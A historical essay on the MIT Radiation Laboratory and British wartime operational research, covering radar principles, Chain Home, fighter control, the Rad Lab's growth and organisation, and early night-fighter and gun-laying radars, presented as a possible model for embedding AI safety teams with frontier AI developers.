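# The MIT Radiation Laboratory and wartime operational research as models of urgent applied science

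## Radar, air defence and the first operational researchers, 1934 to 1940

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States tried two ways of putting scientists close to the people who used their work. The MIT Radiation Laboratory (the Rad Lab) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designed radar sets between 1940 and 1945 in close contact with the airmen and sailors who would operate them. In Britain, small groups of mostly civilian scientists worked inside military headquarters, analysing current operations and advising the officers who directed them. This was called operational research (OR), or operations research in the United States. Both are forms of embedding, which means placing researchers inside the organisation that operates or deploys what they study, with access to its records and decision-makers. AI safety teams now work beside the developers of frontier models, the AI models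 at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Whether these teams should copy the Rad Lab, the operational researchers or neither depends on what the wartime scientists did and why it worked.

### How radar finds an aircraft

A radar transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, and a receiver picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Because the pulse travels out and back, an echo that returns after a time *t* comes from a distance *R* = *ct*/2. An aircraft 150 kilometres away returns an echo after a thousandth of a second. Even the earliest sets measured range well, because timing the echo requires good electronics but not a large aerial.

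Direction is harder to measure. Waves leave every part of an aerial's face, and straight ahead they arrive in step and reinforce one another. At an angle θ to one side, waves from the far edge travel further than waves from the near edge by *D* sin θ, where *D* is the aerial's width. When that difference reaches one wavelength, λ, the waves from one half of the aerial cancel those from the other half. The beam therefore fades out at an angle of about λ/*D* radians, which engineers also use as a rough figure for the beam's width.

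The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the diameter of the aerial. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish one metre across, roughly the size that fits in an aircraft, gives a beam of 0.1 radian, or a little under 6 degrees, which is about one kilometre wide at a distance of ten. At 1.5 metres the same calculation gives 86 degrees. The approximation is poor for angles that large, but the beam would still cover nearly everything in front of the dish. A 6-degree beam at 1.5 metres needs an aerial 15 metres wide, which no aircraft could carry. Radar with a narrow beam from a small aerial became practical only with the cavity magnetron, the British valve of 1940 that produced enough power at these short wavelengths. Until then British air defence used much longer wavelengths, and the first operational researchers spent most of their time on the defects of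 those radars.

### The Tizard committee and Chain Home

In 1934 Britain had too few aircraft and too little warning of attack. Cortes (2026) reports in *The Strategy of the Boffins* that fighters intercepted only two in every five attackers in the RAF's air exercise that year. An official report that November estimated that fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning against bombers flying at 250 miles an hour, so the bombers had to be detected about 70 miles from the coast. Nothing in service could do that. The Army had sound locators, but Derek Wood, in a talk printed in Probert and Cox's *The Battle Re-Thought* (1991), calls them useless because a flock of birds or heavy footsteps outside would drown out the signal.

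In December 1934 the Air Ministry, the government department in charge of the RAF, formed a committee to find out whether recent science could help with air defence. Its chairman was Henry Tizard, a chemist and former pilot who ran Imperial College in London. Its members included the physicist Patrick Blackett and the physiologist A. V. Hill, and it could only make recommendations. Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer at the National Physical Laboratory, and his colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated for the committee that a radio "death ray" was impractical. Wilkins remembered a 1932 Post Office report about aircraft disturbing radio signals, and the two men proposed using radio to detect aircraft instead. In the Daventry experiment on 26 February 1935, Watson-Watt detected an aircraft from the radio waves it reflected (Grant 2024). Sir Hugh Dowding, then the Air Council member responsible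 for research, had held back the money until he saw a demonstration.

*The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the Air Ministry's official history, records that Watson-Watt's team began work in May 1935 on a disused airfield at Orfordness in Suffolk, with a first-year budget of £12,300. By the end of July they could follow a known aircraft out to 39 miles. They then moved down the coast to Bawdsey Manor, a Victorian mansion that became the Bawdsey Research Station. In December 1935, Cortes writes, Parliament approved £60,000 for the first five stations of a coastal chain. By September 1939 there were twenty, at an eventual cost of £10 million. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, joined the committee and pressed for infrared detection and aerial mines until other members resigned in protest and the Air Ministry re-formed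 the committee without him.

The coastal stations, called Chain Home, worked at wavelengths of 11 to 13 metres. At 12 metres, a 6-degree beam needs an aerial 120 metres wide, so the designers did without a beam. Fixed aerials transmitted over a wide stretch of sea, and crossed receiving aerials gave a rough bearing. Range was accurate to within a mile or two, but errors in bearing could misplace an aircraft by as much as 20 miles. Operators estimated height by comparing the echo in two aerials at different levels on the mast, which worked only for aircraft up to about 6 degrees above the horizon.

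*The Battle of Britain*, Dowding's official despatch on the fighting of 1940 (Dowding, 1946), puts the stations about 30 miles apart, with an average effective range of about 80 miles. They could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, so the RAF began adding smaller Chain Home Low stations at the end of 1939. These used 1.5-metre waves and rotating aerials, which gave accurate bearings out to about 30 miles but no reliable heights.

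### From detection to interception

A report four minutes old puts a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour some 17 miles from its true position. Tizard saw this problem before the chain existed, and in July 1936 he asked the Air Ministry for trials to find out how long fighters would take to intercept a bomber if controllers learned its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast. Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* reconstructs the trials from the correspondence. Her father, Sholto Douglas, arranged them for the Air Ministry. The trials began at Biggin Hill airfield in Kent on 5 August, with a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins.

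Someone soon suggested a machine to calculate the fighters' course, but the officers preferred dead reckoning and a practised eye. Tizard gave them a shortcut that became known as the "Tizzy Angle". The controller drew a line on the map from fighter to bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's track, and sent the fighter off at the same angle from the other end of the line. The two tracks and the line formed an isosceles triangle, so aircraft flying at equal speeds would reach its tip together. If the bomber turned, the controller drew a new line.

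At first the bombers flew straight, at an agreed height and from a known starting point, and the fighters met them in 26 of 28 runs. Then the bombers began to change course, height and speed as they liked. By April 1937 the controllers were bringing fighters within three miles of these bombers in 85 per cent of 20 runs. Cortes gives a rate of 90 per cent by the end of 1936, for daylight raids at constant height. No radar station had yet taken part, so the trials tested how well controllers could steer fighters when they had fair information about the target, but not whether radar could supply that information. Three miles is also a long way to see another aircraft in poor weather.

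The radar stations alone could not provide a clear picture of incoming raids. In the first exercise with Fighter Command, the RAF division that defended Britain, the plan was to send positions down telephone lines to a device that showed them as a bright spot on a map. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the device was so unreliable that the team soon gave up on it and telephoned the results instead. A more serious problem arose when several stations reported the same raid, because each placed it somewhere different. Wood says the plots on the map looked like a spider's web. In August 1937, according to Historic England's chronology, the Bawdsey scientists set up a "filter room" to sort out the conflicting reports.

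The filterers' best method was range-cutting, which used the stations' accurate ranges and ignored their bearings. A filterer drew an arc around each of two stations, at the range it had measured, and marked the point where the arcs crossed. If two stations stand a distance *d* apart on a straight coast and measure ranges *r*₁ and *r*₂, the aircraft's position along the coast, counted from the midpoint between them, is (*r*₁² − *r*₂²)/2*d*. For a raid 60 miles out and stations 30 miles apart, a one-mile error in each range, in opposite directions, moves this position by about four miles. The position given by one station's bearing could be wrong by five times as much.

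Filterers also dropped bogus tracks and straightened zigzags. The cleaned track went to the operations room at Fighter Command's headquarters and, at the same time, to the groups, which each defended a region, and on to their sectors. The group decided which squadrons should take off, and the sector controller spoke to the pilots by radio and steered them using the methods developed in the Biggin Hill trials. There was no radar over land, so volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked raids there by eye and ear.

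Writers disagree about who deserves the credit for this system. Wood gives most of it to Dowding, who took over Fighter Command in July 1936. Cortes traces the concepts to the Tizard committee, and Campbell thinks historians have overlooked officers such as her father. Wood also notes that Major-General E. B. Ashmore had built a system for London by 1918 with gridded maps, common counters and a fixed sequence of reports. This matters for any comparison with later cases because the scientists of the 1930s joined an organisation that already had long practice in passing on reports and acting on them.

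### The scientists at Stanmore

The phrase "operational research" dates from the air exercises of 1938. It seems to have come from A. P. Rowe, the superintendent at Bawdsey, who applied it to a team under E. C. Williams that was studying how to plot and filter radar reports. The team flew test aircraft, redrew the filtered tracks on paper and worked out each station's errors. It also found that RAF personnel who had worked the sets for two or three hours a day over six months were better observers than the scientists, who knew the equipment but lacked the practice. A second team, under G. A. Roberts, sat in the operations rooms of the fighter groups and watched controllers use the information.

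In the summer of 1939 Williams's team moved to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory in Stanmore, north-west of London, to observe the filter room in its first major test under RAF control. Dowding found the scientists so useful that he asked for a permanent section. When war broke out in September, both teams were there under Harold Larnder, a radio engineer from Bawdsey. The group became the Stanmore Research Section in February 1940 and the Operational Research Section (ORS) of Fighter Command in 1941, and other commands set up similar sections.

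The RAF took the unusual step of putting civilians into a fighting headquarters, and the Air Ministry's history gives three reasons. Apart from two or three officers, only the Bawdsey staff understood radar. The RAF's own technical officers were more interested in the equipment than in its implications for air fighting. Scientists on the spot could also tell Bawdsey what the next sets needed to do. Watson-Watt later defined operational research as the scientific investigation of real operations, past, present or imminent, at the request of the people responsible for them, to improve similar operations. The arrangement closely fits this definition. By 1941, according to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*, the term also covered advice on tactics and planning in which new technology played no great part.

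At first the scientists stood watch in the filter room day and night, and the Bawdsey team was so small that it had to recruit more civilians to cover the shifts. The scientists helped the filter officers, many of whom had little training in how radar worked, to judge conflicting reports. Heights were the hardest to judge. In one case the evidence on a German Dornier bomber off Lincolnshire was contradictory and included a direct reading of 5,000 feet. The scientific observer settled on 18,000 feet, and fighters found the aircraft there. The section had only rules of thumb for estimating the number of aircraft. For example, if one station reported one aircraft and another reported three, the filterer should take three.

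From October 1939 the section analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. Other results came from working close to the officers. A scientist noticed that the tracks of low-flying aircraft off the Thames estuary faded at certain points, guessed that the aircraft were laying mines there, and told the naval liaison officer next door. The Admiralty acted on the report at once. The tracks proved an unreliable guide to the mines, but the Navy kept asking for them.

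The first filterers were non-commissioned wireless operators who lacked the authority to overrule a radar station. Early in 1940 the section's scientists recommended that filterers be commissioned officers, and Fighter Command agreed. The RAF's selection centre believed that stockbrokers would make the best recruits, and the section worked with psychologists at Cambridge on tests to use instead. It also persuaded headquarters to let every station shut down for an hour's maintenance each day, arguing that a planned gap in cover would prevent more disruptive random failures.

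The mass raids of late summer 1940 overloaded the system, and the section timed radar operators, tellers (who read out the plots) and plotters to find which stage limited it. Its report recommended, among other things, moving filtering from the single room at Stanmore to the group headquarters. The RAF had already begun this change in northern Scotland and the west of England, and the rest of the chain followed.

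It is hard to say how much of Fighter Command's performance came from the section. The Air Ministry's history relies mainly on accounts that the research sections themselves prepared after the war, and according to its preface, many of the results came from scientists and staff officers working together. Kirby and Capey observe in *The air defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940* that after 1935 the scientific effort concentrated on fighter interception and neglected the bomber force.

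### The fighter-loss calculation of May 1940

In May 1940 German armies broke through in France, and the French government asked for ten more fighter squadrons. Dowding wanted to keep them in Britain. At his request the section made a few calculations of how soon Fighter Command would stop being effective if it kept losing aircraft at the rate seen in France. The Air Ministry's history calls the mathematics very simple and the figures crude, but treats the episode as a milestone because a commander had asked his scientists for help with a question of high policy.

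A force of *S* aircraft that loses *L* a day and receives *R* replacements a day lasts about *S*/(*L* − *R*) days. Dowding's despatch gives a loss of 250 Hurricanes between 8 and 18 May, or 25 a day, and an output of about two a day at the start of the war. He counted the equivalent of 34 squadrons in September 1939, or 544 aircraft at 16 per squadron. With those numbers the force would last 24 days, or 36 if output rose to ten a day. This example uses Dowding's figures, not the section's, and treats all his fighters as Hurricanes, but it shows why the exact inputs hardly mattered.

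Accounts differ on what the calculation achieved. An obituary of Larnder credits him with graphs, drawn the night before, that helped Dowding persuade Churchill. The Air Ministry's history says only that Dowding "presumably used" the section's work. Dowding's own account says that his arguments succeeded before the War Cabinet, and mentions neither graphs nor scientists.

Sebastian Cox, in his introduction to a reprint of Dowding's *Battle of Britain Despatch*, doubts that even Dowding was decisive. According to the Cabinet minutes, Sir Cyril Newall, the head of the RAF, did most of the talking. The next day, with Dowding absent, the Cabinet changed its mind and decided to send the equivalent of four more squadrons, with perhaps two to follow. Newall got that decision reversed as well, and Hurricane squadrons instead flew out to France and back. The graphs did not form Dowding's opinion,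 since he had warned in July 1939 that sending six extra squadrons to France would gravely endanger the defence of Britain. The section probably gave him clear support for a view he had held for almost a year, and there is no good evidence that it persuaded the Cabinet.

The calculation of fighter losses also left out the hardest part of Newall's decision, which was judging whether the French front could still hold. According to the obituary, the Battle of Britain proved Dowding right, and every fighter at home did count once France had fallen. But Cox argues that if more squadrons could have stopped the German advance, sending them would have been the best defence of Britain, because it would have kept the Luftwaffe out of airfields across the Channel.

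## How the Radiation Laboratory grew from 30 physicists to 3,900 staff

In September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, Henry Tizard was in Washington with a small British mission that had brought military secrets to share. A. V. Hill, a member of Tizard's old air defence committee, had gone there in the spring to explore an exchange but had no authority to disclose anything. After France fell in June, the British ambassador proposed a full exchange of secrets, and President Roosevelt agreed in July. The most valuable item the mission brought was a cavity magnetron, a device John Randall and Harry Boot had invented at the University of Birmingham that February.

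A cavity magnetron is a copper block with a hot cathode in a central hole and a ring of smaller cavities around it, each open to the hole through a slot. A high voltage pulls electrons from the cathode towards the copper, and a magnet bends their paths so they circle past the slots. The electrons make the cavities resonate, much as breath across the neck of a bottle makes the air hum. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength of the microwaves the magnetron produces.

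The magnetron mattered because of its power. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the target, according to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of the American research effort. Maximum range therefore grows only as the fourth root of the transmitter's power, so doubling the power extends it by just 19 per cent. The best American valve for 10-centimetre waves, the klystron, gave about one watt. The magnetron gave over 10,000 watts when scientists ran it at a Bell laboratory in New Jersey on 6 October, according to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022). If nothing else changed, that increase in power would give a radar about ten times the range.

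### Six weeks from magnetron to laboratory

The Americans already had an organisation that could use it. In June Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, had taken a one-page plan to Roosevelt and within fifteen minutes won approval for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which would pay civilian scientists to work on military problems. Karl Compton, the president of MIT, ran its detection division and assigned microwaves to a section under Alfred Loomis, a wealthy New York lawyer and banker with a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park. The other members of this Microwave Committee came from Bell, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse, Sperry, MIT and the University of California, whose representative was Ernest Lawrence, the leading builder of cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles with high-frequency voltages). The committee spent the summer studying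 Army and Navy radar and decided that microwaves had great promise, but it could get no further without a more powerful valve.

Members of the committee first saw the magnetron as Loomis's guests on the weekend of 28 September. The British urged them to set up a large central laboratory like the three that Britain already had. The NDRC had no power to run laboratories, but it could sign contracts with institutions that ran them. It considered the Carnegie Institution, an airfield in Washington and space at Bell before choosing MIT. MIT was near the sea, could use Boston's airport and, according to Baxter, already employed nearly twenty people who had worked on microwaves. Compton was reluctant, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a radar laboratory that MIT founded after the war, says he worried about the effect on the campus.

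On 15 October Lawrence telephoned Lee DuBridge, a nuclear physicist who headed the physics department at the University of Rochester, and asked him to come to New York. DuBridge agreed the next day to direct the laboratory. On the 17th Compton agreed to host it, and on the 18th the Microwave Committee voted for it. The NDRC approved $455,000 on the 25th. Research began on 10 November, 43 days after the weekend at Tuxedo Park, but MIT and the NDRC did not sign the contract until February. The founders called it the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would assume it did nuclear physics, which then seemed irrelevant to the war.

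The British had brought a list of what they needed, and it became the laboratory's first three projects:

- a 10-centimetre radar that would let night fighters find bombers in the dark;
- a radar accurate enough to aim anti-aircraft guns;
- a long-range navigation system for aircraft, later called Loran, which used much longer waves.

The night-fighter radar had first priority. The staff gave themselves until early January to get a microwave radar working, and on 4 January 1941 a set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from the Boston skyline.

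### Staff, money and output

DuBridge told Aaserud (1986) in *Interview of Lee DuBridge* that he had expected to employ 30 or 40 people. The laboratory had about 20 scientists in November 1940 and about 30 physicists by mid-December, along with three guards, two stockroom men and a secretary.

| Date | People | Floor space (square feet) | Square feet per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | about 36 | about 10,000 | about 280 |
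| Early 1942 | about 500 | 111,000 | about 220 |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | more than 400,000 | just over 100 |

The laboratory grew from 30 people in October 1940 to 3,897 in August 1945, which is just over seven doublings in 58 months, or one about every 8.3 months. Until early 1942 it doubled in size every three months or so, and for nearly all of that time the United States was at peace. From then until August 1945 it doubled about every 14 months. The second period was harder to manage, since the laboratory was adding about 80 people a month instead of about 35. If it had doubled at a steady rate after early 1942, it would have had about 1,000 people in the spring of 1943 and 2,000 in the summer of 1944, though actual hiring was probably less even.

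Comparing 30 with 3,897 also overstates the growth, because the first figure counts only physicists and the second counts all staff. In August 1945 the laboratory had 1,189 scientists and engineers, 1,301 other men and 1,407 other women. Growth from 30 to 1,189 means doubling about every 11 months. Greenstein's *Lee Alvin DuBridge* (1997) gives a figure of 4,000 scientists and engineers, which is more than three times too high. The laboratory employed 6,215 people over the whole war, about 2,300 of whom were not there at the August 1945 peak.

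The fullest source is *Radar in World War II*, which Henry Guerlac wrote as the laboratory's own historian. It went unpublished for about forty years. DuBridge said the manuscript took so long that publishers thought readers had lost interest in war science, while The Scientist's *Detecting Radar's Development* attributes the delay to inventors who feared for their patent rights. MIT gave the staff a shorter account, *Five years at the Radiation Laboratory* (1946), as the laboratory dispersed. Both histories come from inside the institution, as do the oral histories. Their headcounts are probably sound, but their accounts of how well everyone got on deserve more caution.

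By 1945 the laboratory was spending close to $4 million a month, so the original grant would have lasted less than four days. MIT received $106.8 million in wartime research contracts from the NDRC and its parent agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and 94 per cent of MIT's government contract money went on radar. This implies that the Rad Lab cost around $100 million in total, between a fifth and a quarter of OSRD's research spending.

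For this money the laboratory designed over 100 radar systems. Baxter's figure of about 150 covers the whole radar division of the NDRC, which also paid other universities and companies. The American Institute of Physics' *MIT Radiation Laboratory records* credits the Rad Lab with almost half of the radar deployed in the war. This is best read as a share of American equipment by value. The American services had received $3 billion worth of radar by July 1945, and industry built about $1.5 billion worth to the laboratory's designs. Another estimate is $1.35 billion, or 45 per cent of the total.

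The Rad Lab and its model shop, the Research Construction Company, directly supplied only about $25 million of this $1.5 billion of radar, in rush orders for small numbers of sets. The laboratory's main product was designs, and each dollar of research led to about 15 dollars of factory output. MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* is wrong to say that the laboratory "constructed" the $1.5 billion of radar.

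### Hiring friends

The first recruits came from nuclear physics because Lawrence knew many people in the field. In late October 1940 MIT held a conference on applied nuclear physics for some 600 people, and attendees noticed the many sessions on microwaves and the many private meetings. At a lunch on 30 October, Loomis and Compton explained the project to about two dozen physicists who had signed secrecy agreements. I. I. Rabi of Columbia University joined within weeks and brought two of his students.

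Recruits then recruited others. Robert Bacher, a physicist at Cornell, visited around Christmas 1940 and decided to join, and his younger colleague Gerald Tape followed in February 1942. Tape recalls in ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* that at first he knew only that the Radiation Laboratory was a laboratory at MIT. According to ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*, Louis Moose, a young electrical engineer, came from Berkeley in May 1941 because his professor asked him to. By 1945 the staff came from 69 academic institutions.

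Cyclotron builders were used to working with high-frequency equipment, making their own apparatus and working in teams. DuBridge's team at Rochester had built a cyclotron with borrowed metal, free generators and $4,000 in cash. But DuBridge insisted to Aaserud that nothing in his training had prepared him for radar or for a large administrative job, and that microwave technology was completely unfamiliar to him and most of the others. If so, the personal network helped mainly by quickly filling the laboratory with able people who already trusted one another.

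Nearly all the Radiation Laboratory's group leaders were physicists. Frederick Terman, an engineer from Stanford, set up a sister laboratory for jamming enemy radar and staffed it mostly with engineers. DuBridge thought the difference arose because each man had hired his friends, and had nothing to do with the work. Moose noticed a slight bias towards physicists at the Radiation Laboratory but did not think it serious.

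### Who was in charge

Under the contract, the government repaid the full cost of the work, including a share of MIT's overheads, and took ownership of any inventions. MIT managed the buildings, security and accounts. DuBridge and his colleagues, few of whom came from MIT, directed the technical work. Unlike the staff of the equivalent British laboratory, they were not civil servants. In *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, DuBridge (1946) described the MIT laboratory as a "quasi-governmental agency".

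The scientists at Stanmore worked in a commander's headquarters on the problems he gave them, but the Rad Lab had its own budget and could work on a radar that no officer had requested. In his foreword to Baxter's history, Bush considers this independence the essential feature of the whole American research organisation. He also warns that an organisation that worked well between 1940 and 1945 might not suit later conditions.

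DuBridge ran the laboratory with two deputies. F. Wheeler Loomis, a physicist unrelated to Alfred, handled personnel and administration, and staff joked that DuBridge said yes and Loomis said no. Rabi headed research, and anyone with a technical problem could go to him. Hackaday reports that he judged new proposals by asking, "How many Germans will it kill?" A steering committee of the directors and division heads met every week to set priorities and left the details to the teams.

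The 30 or more group leaders also met every week or two to exchange news. Military projects usually kept each team ignorant of the others' work, but DuBridge allowed no secrecy inside the laboratory, except about jamming while Terman's group was still there. A team with a poor receiver could ask the receiver group for a better one, and an improvement made for one radar soon turned up in others. DuBridge credited part of the laboratory's success to this openness.

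He also credited scientists' freedom from "non-scientific control", but admitted that such control had begun to grow in the last year or two. By then the laboratory had thousands of employees and hundreds of suppliers, so some increase in control was probably unavoidable.

### The reorganisation of 1942

In November 1940 the physicists split the work on a radar into eight sections. Seven took one subject each (the pulse generator, transmitting valves, aerials, receivers, theory, display tubes and klystrons), and the eighth put the pieces together. Rabi recalled that people chose sections the way boys pick baseball teams. The arrangement suited 30 people building one radar.

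By early 1942 the laboratory had about 500 people at five sites, and DuBridge estimated that it needed to grow sixfold. It was now doing research, engineering, small-scale production, installation and training for many radars at once. Some of the staff wanted to organise the work by component, which would put the receiver experts together but leave nobody responsible for delivering a complete night-fighter set. Others wanted to organise it by system, which would give each radar an owner but might leave several teams solving the same receiver problem separately.

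In March 1942 DuBridge combined two ways of organising the laboratory. Some divisions developed components, and others developed complete radars for aircraft, for ground and ship use, for gun control and for special purposes. He and the steering committee picked the best leaders first and then drew the divisions around them, so the organisation, in DuBridge's words, "was built around the men available". That makes the Rad Lab's chart hard to copy, because another laboratory would have different leaders. The mixed structure lasted while the staff grew nearly eightfold.

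Growth also strained pay and floor space. Physicists on leave from universities kept salaries tied to their old posts, while recruits from industry earned more for similar work. The gap grew so wide that the 1942 reorganisation brought in merit rises to protect morale. Floor space per person fell by more than half between early 1942 and 1945, even though MIT put up new buildings as fast as it could. Compton complained about the rented rooms scattered around Cambridge.

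### Quarrels over men and priorities

The laboratory depended on young men because they had learned techniques that older physicists had not, but the Army wanted to conscript them. In the spring of 1944 the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty of them. Compton protested to the War Department that morale was at "an all-time low" and that nine-tenths of his most effective colleagues' worrying was about the draft. Bush's office intervened and the men stayed. The laboratory hired and trained women for jobs that did not require a physics degree, and by 1945 women made up 36 per cent of its workforce. About as many worked in technical jobs that men had usually done as in clerical jobs.

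Setting priorities meant arguing with the armed services. When the physicists proposed a new radar, officers would often answer that no written military requirement for it existed. DuBridge told Aaserud that Rabi would then pound the table and tell them there ought to be one. DuBridge wrote that the laboratory tried to foresee needs by studying the course of the war, and that persuading the military often took strenuous selling. Both accounts give only his side and leave out any proposals the officers were right to reject.

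The Rad Lab lost physicists to the atomic bomb project, which nobody at MIT could refuse. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* recounts that in November 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who was organising the Los Alamos laboratory, told the NDRC that the job was impossible without far more people. In 1943 he recruited Bacher to head experimental physics there, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Bacher's Interview*. Bacher left two years before the Rad Lab reached its largest size, so he cannot have been one of the people who, as Greenstein writes, DuBridge released to Los Alamos as the Rad Lab's mission wound down. The network that had brought the physicists to MIT so quickly also made it easy for Oppenheimer to find them.

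Some of the work came too late. The British had wanted the night-fighter radar to stop German night raids on their cities. An experimental set flew in March 1941, but the heavy raids ended in May, and Greenstein says it took another year to mount the radar on the Black Widow, the American night fighter. The test flights also showed that the radar could detect surfaced submarines three miles away, a use outside the three original projects. Late in the war, the laboratory's parent agency organised a Pacific branch to support radar in the field, but Japan surrendered before the branch was fully running.

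After succeeding at 10 and then 3 centimetres, the laboratory moved to 1.25 centimetres to narrow the beam further. Water vapour absorbs radio waves strongly near that wavelength, so the new sets lost much of their range in humid air, and the war ended before they saw much service.

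## How radar sets were developed with the people who used them

The Rad Lab's founders expected to build only a rough working model of each radar, called a breadboard, and to leave the rest to a manufacturer if the Army or Navy accepted it. According to the National Defense Research Committee's 1946 summary of its radar work, which the Rad Lab's director and historian helped to write, such handovers succeeded in only a few cases. Most of these involved Western Electric, which could call on Bell's laboratories. Other firms had never built anything like a radar, and many of the parts were as new as the radar itself. So the laboratory's staff worked on each set from the first talks with officers until it reached the front, and then dealt with the faults that users reported.

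### From a military problem to a factory

Work on a new radar ideally started with a military problem. The laboratory asked officers to describe the operation, including the tactics that had failed, rather than specify the weight and power of a set. Its staff would then propose a design and sometimes new tactics to go with it. These discussions could take weeks. By early 1945 about fifty officers visited on an average day, and as many as 150 others stayed longer to train or help on a project.

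A project engineer then took charge of the radar. The component groups built the parts, the engineer's team assembled them, and the staff tried the set on a roof before moving it to an aircraft, a ship or a truck. In the spring of 1941 the staff put a radar meant for aircraft on an old destroyer, the *Semmes*, with a display that mapped the echoes around the ship. The set was working by 14 May, and the Navy ordered a production version on 30 June.

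The staff also put a similar set in a truck on Deer Island in Boston Harbor to collect data on detecting ships. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, the officers guarding the harbor asked for the set and used it day and night. The Army wanted fifty more, but a factory would have needed time to prepare. The laboratory's model shop, the Research Construction Company, had opened only a month earlier, but it finished all fifty during 1942. Small batches like this one gave the services sets to use while a factory prepared for mass production. They also exposed faults when only dozens of sets needed correcting, rather than thousands.

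For mass production the laboratory had to train its own suppliers. A car maker produced the aerial mounts for one radar, and a lock maker produced microwave fittings. The laboratory's transition office kept records of which plants had spare capacity. Each chosen firm sent engineers to MIT to learn the job, drew up its own designs for the laboratory to approve, and got a small "educational" order so it could start production before the large order arrived. Philco took one set from laboratory model to full production in nine months, which the NDRC's summary treats as an extraordinary feat. By June 1943 the services had received nearly 6,000 sets of Rad Lab design and had 22,000 more on order, or eleven months' work at the rate at the time of about 2,000 a month.

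### The first night-fighter radars

The Rad Lab learned partly from British mistakes. In June 1939, scientists at Bawdsey had an experimental aircraft interception (AI) radar working in the air, and they showed it to Dowding around 1 August. The Air Ministry then asked for thirty aircraft with radar within thirty days. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar* (1945), an official American account for the public, four were ready when war broke out and all thirty by the end of September. The airborne group also had to leave Bawdsey just before the declaration of war. Penley, in *TRE History*, recalls that it moved to Scone, a grass airfield in Scotland.

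The thirty aircraft fitted with radar were not yet effective night fighters. The sets worked at a wavelength of 1.5 metres, and their beam spread in nearly every direction, including straight down. An aircraft flying at 10,000 feet received a huge echo from the ground two miles below, which hid any aircraft more than two miles away. The sets also could not detect very close targets, because the receiver could not pick up an echo while the transmitter was still sending. A pulse lasting two millionths of a second hides everything within 300 metres, and on a dark night a pilot might not see a bomber until he was about that close. The radar therefore worked only between these two distances, and someone had to guide the fighter into that range.

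In 1939 nobody on the ground could reliably guide a night fighter close enough to a bomber for the fighter's own radar to find it. The methods from Biggin Hill brought day fighters to within about three miles of a bomber, and the pilots could then find it by sight. At night the RAF needed a new kind of ground radar, with a map-like display on which a single controller could watch both aircraft. The controller steered the fighter to a point one to three miles behind the bomber and slightly below it, then told the crew to switch on their airborne interception (AI) radar. A radar operator in the aircraft directed the pilot until he could see the target. The RAF also needed reliable voice radio and a device that marked the friendly aircraft on the controller's screen. A British crew first destroyed a bomber with the help of AI radar in July 1940, ten months after the rush to fit the sets. The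 Air Ministry got the airborne equipment it had asked for on time, but night interception also depended on the ground radar, the controllers, the radio and the identification device.

E. G. Bowen, who had led the airborne work at Bawdsey, crossed the Atlantic with Tizard and stayed at MIT for more than two years. His British colleagues had calculated that a 10-centimetre set could find a bomber at three or four miles. On 7 February 1941 the Rad Lab's set followed a small aircraft to about two and a half miles, and by March its range had reached six miles. The narrow beam also removed most of the ground echo. The Army gave Western Electric a production contract by mid-1941, and two of the laboratory's scientists went with the experimental set to Bell to help with the design. The resulting SCR-720 became the standard radar of American and British night fighters.

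### The SCR-584 and the flying bombs

Anti-aircraft gunners had to aim well ahead of a bomber, because a shell takes about twenty seconds to reach an aircraft five miles away, and in that time a bomber flying at 300 miles an hour covers more than a mile and a half. Their older American radar, the SCR-268, used waves of about 1.5 metres and was never accurate enough for this. According to the American Physical Society's *Historic Site*, the Germans had also learned to jam it.

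The Rad Lab developed a 10-centimetre radar that followed a target without an operator's help. A six-foot dish at this wavelength gives a beam about three degrees wide, which is far too broad to aim a gun by. The designers therefore pointed the beam slightly to one side of the dish's axis and spun it round that axis. An aircraft exactly on the axis returns a steady echo. If the aircraft is off the axis, the echo grows and fades during each turn, and the moment when it peaks gives the direction of the error (Science Museum Group, *Aerial assembly and pedestal from SCR 584 tracking radar, c.1944*). Motors then turn the dish until the echo is steady again. This method fixed an aircraft's direction to about a tenth of a degree, a thirtieth of the beam's width.

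A prototype was running on an MIT roof in the spring of 1941. To test it, the team connected it to a bomber's gun turret, replaced the guns with a camera and had a friend fly a light aircraft nearby. The photographs showed at once whether the turret was pointing at the aircraft, and by the end of May it was. The team then put the radar in a truck, had it ready for trials by December and took it to the Army's gunners at Fort Monroe in Virginia in February 1942.

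The production version, the SCR-584, largely copied that truck, but it took two more years to reach gun crews in numbers. According to InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584*, which reproduces a Signal Corps laboratory report, the Army approved revised requirements in December 1942, and by August 1943 the Chief Signal Officer had ordered the laboratory to repackage the set. Gunners on the Anzio beachhead in Italy used it successfully in early 1944. The Rad Lab had taken about seven months to get from automatic tracking to a mobile set, and the Army and its suppliers took about three times as long to get from there to the battlefield.

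The radar located the aircraft, and the gun director, an electrical computer that Bell developed with the NDRC's fire control division, predicted where it would go. At five miles, an error of a tenth of a degree puts the aircraft's position off by about 14 metres. If the director calculated a bomber's speed from two positions ten seconds apart, each wrong by 14 metres in opposite directions, its estimate would be off by 2.8 metres a second, and a shell arriving twenty seconds later would miss by 70 metres. The director therefore had to combine many readings, and it needed a radar that supplied them smoothly. The Joint Board writes that the two machines had developed together "partly by accident".

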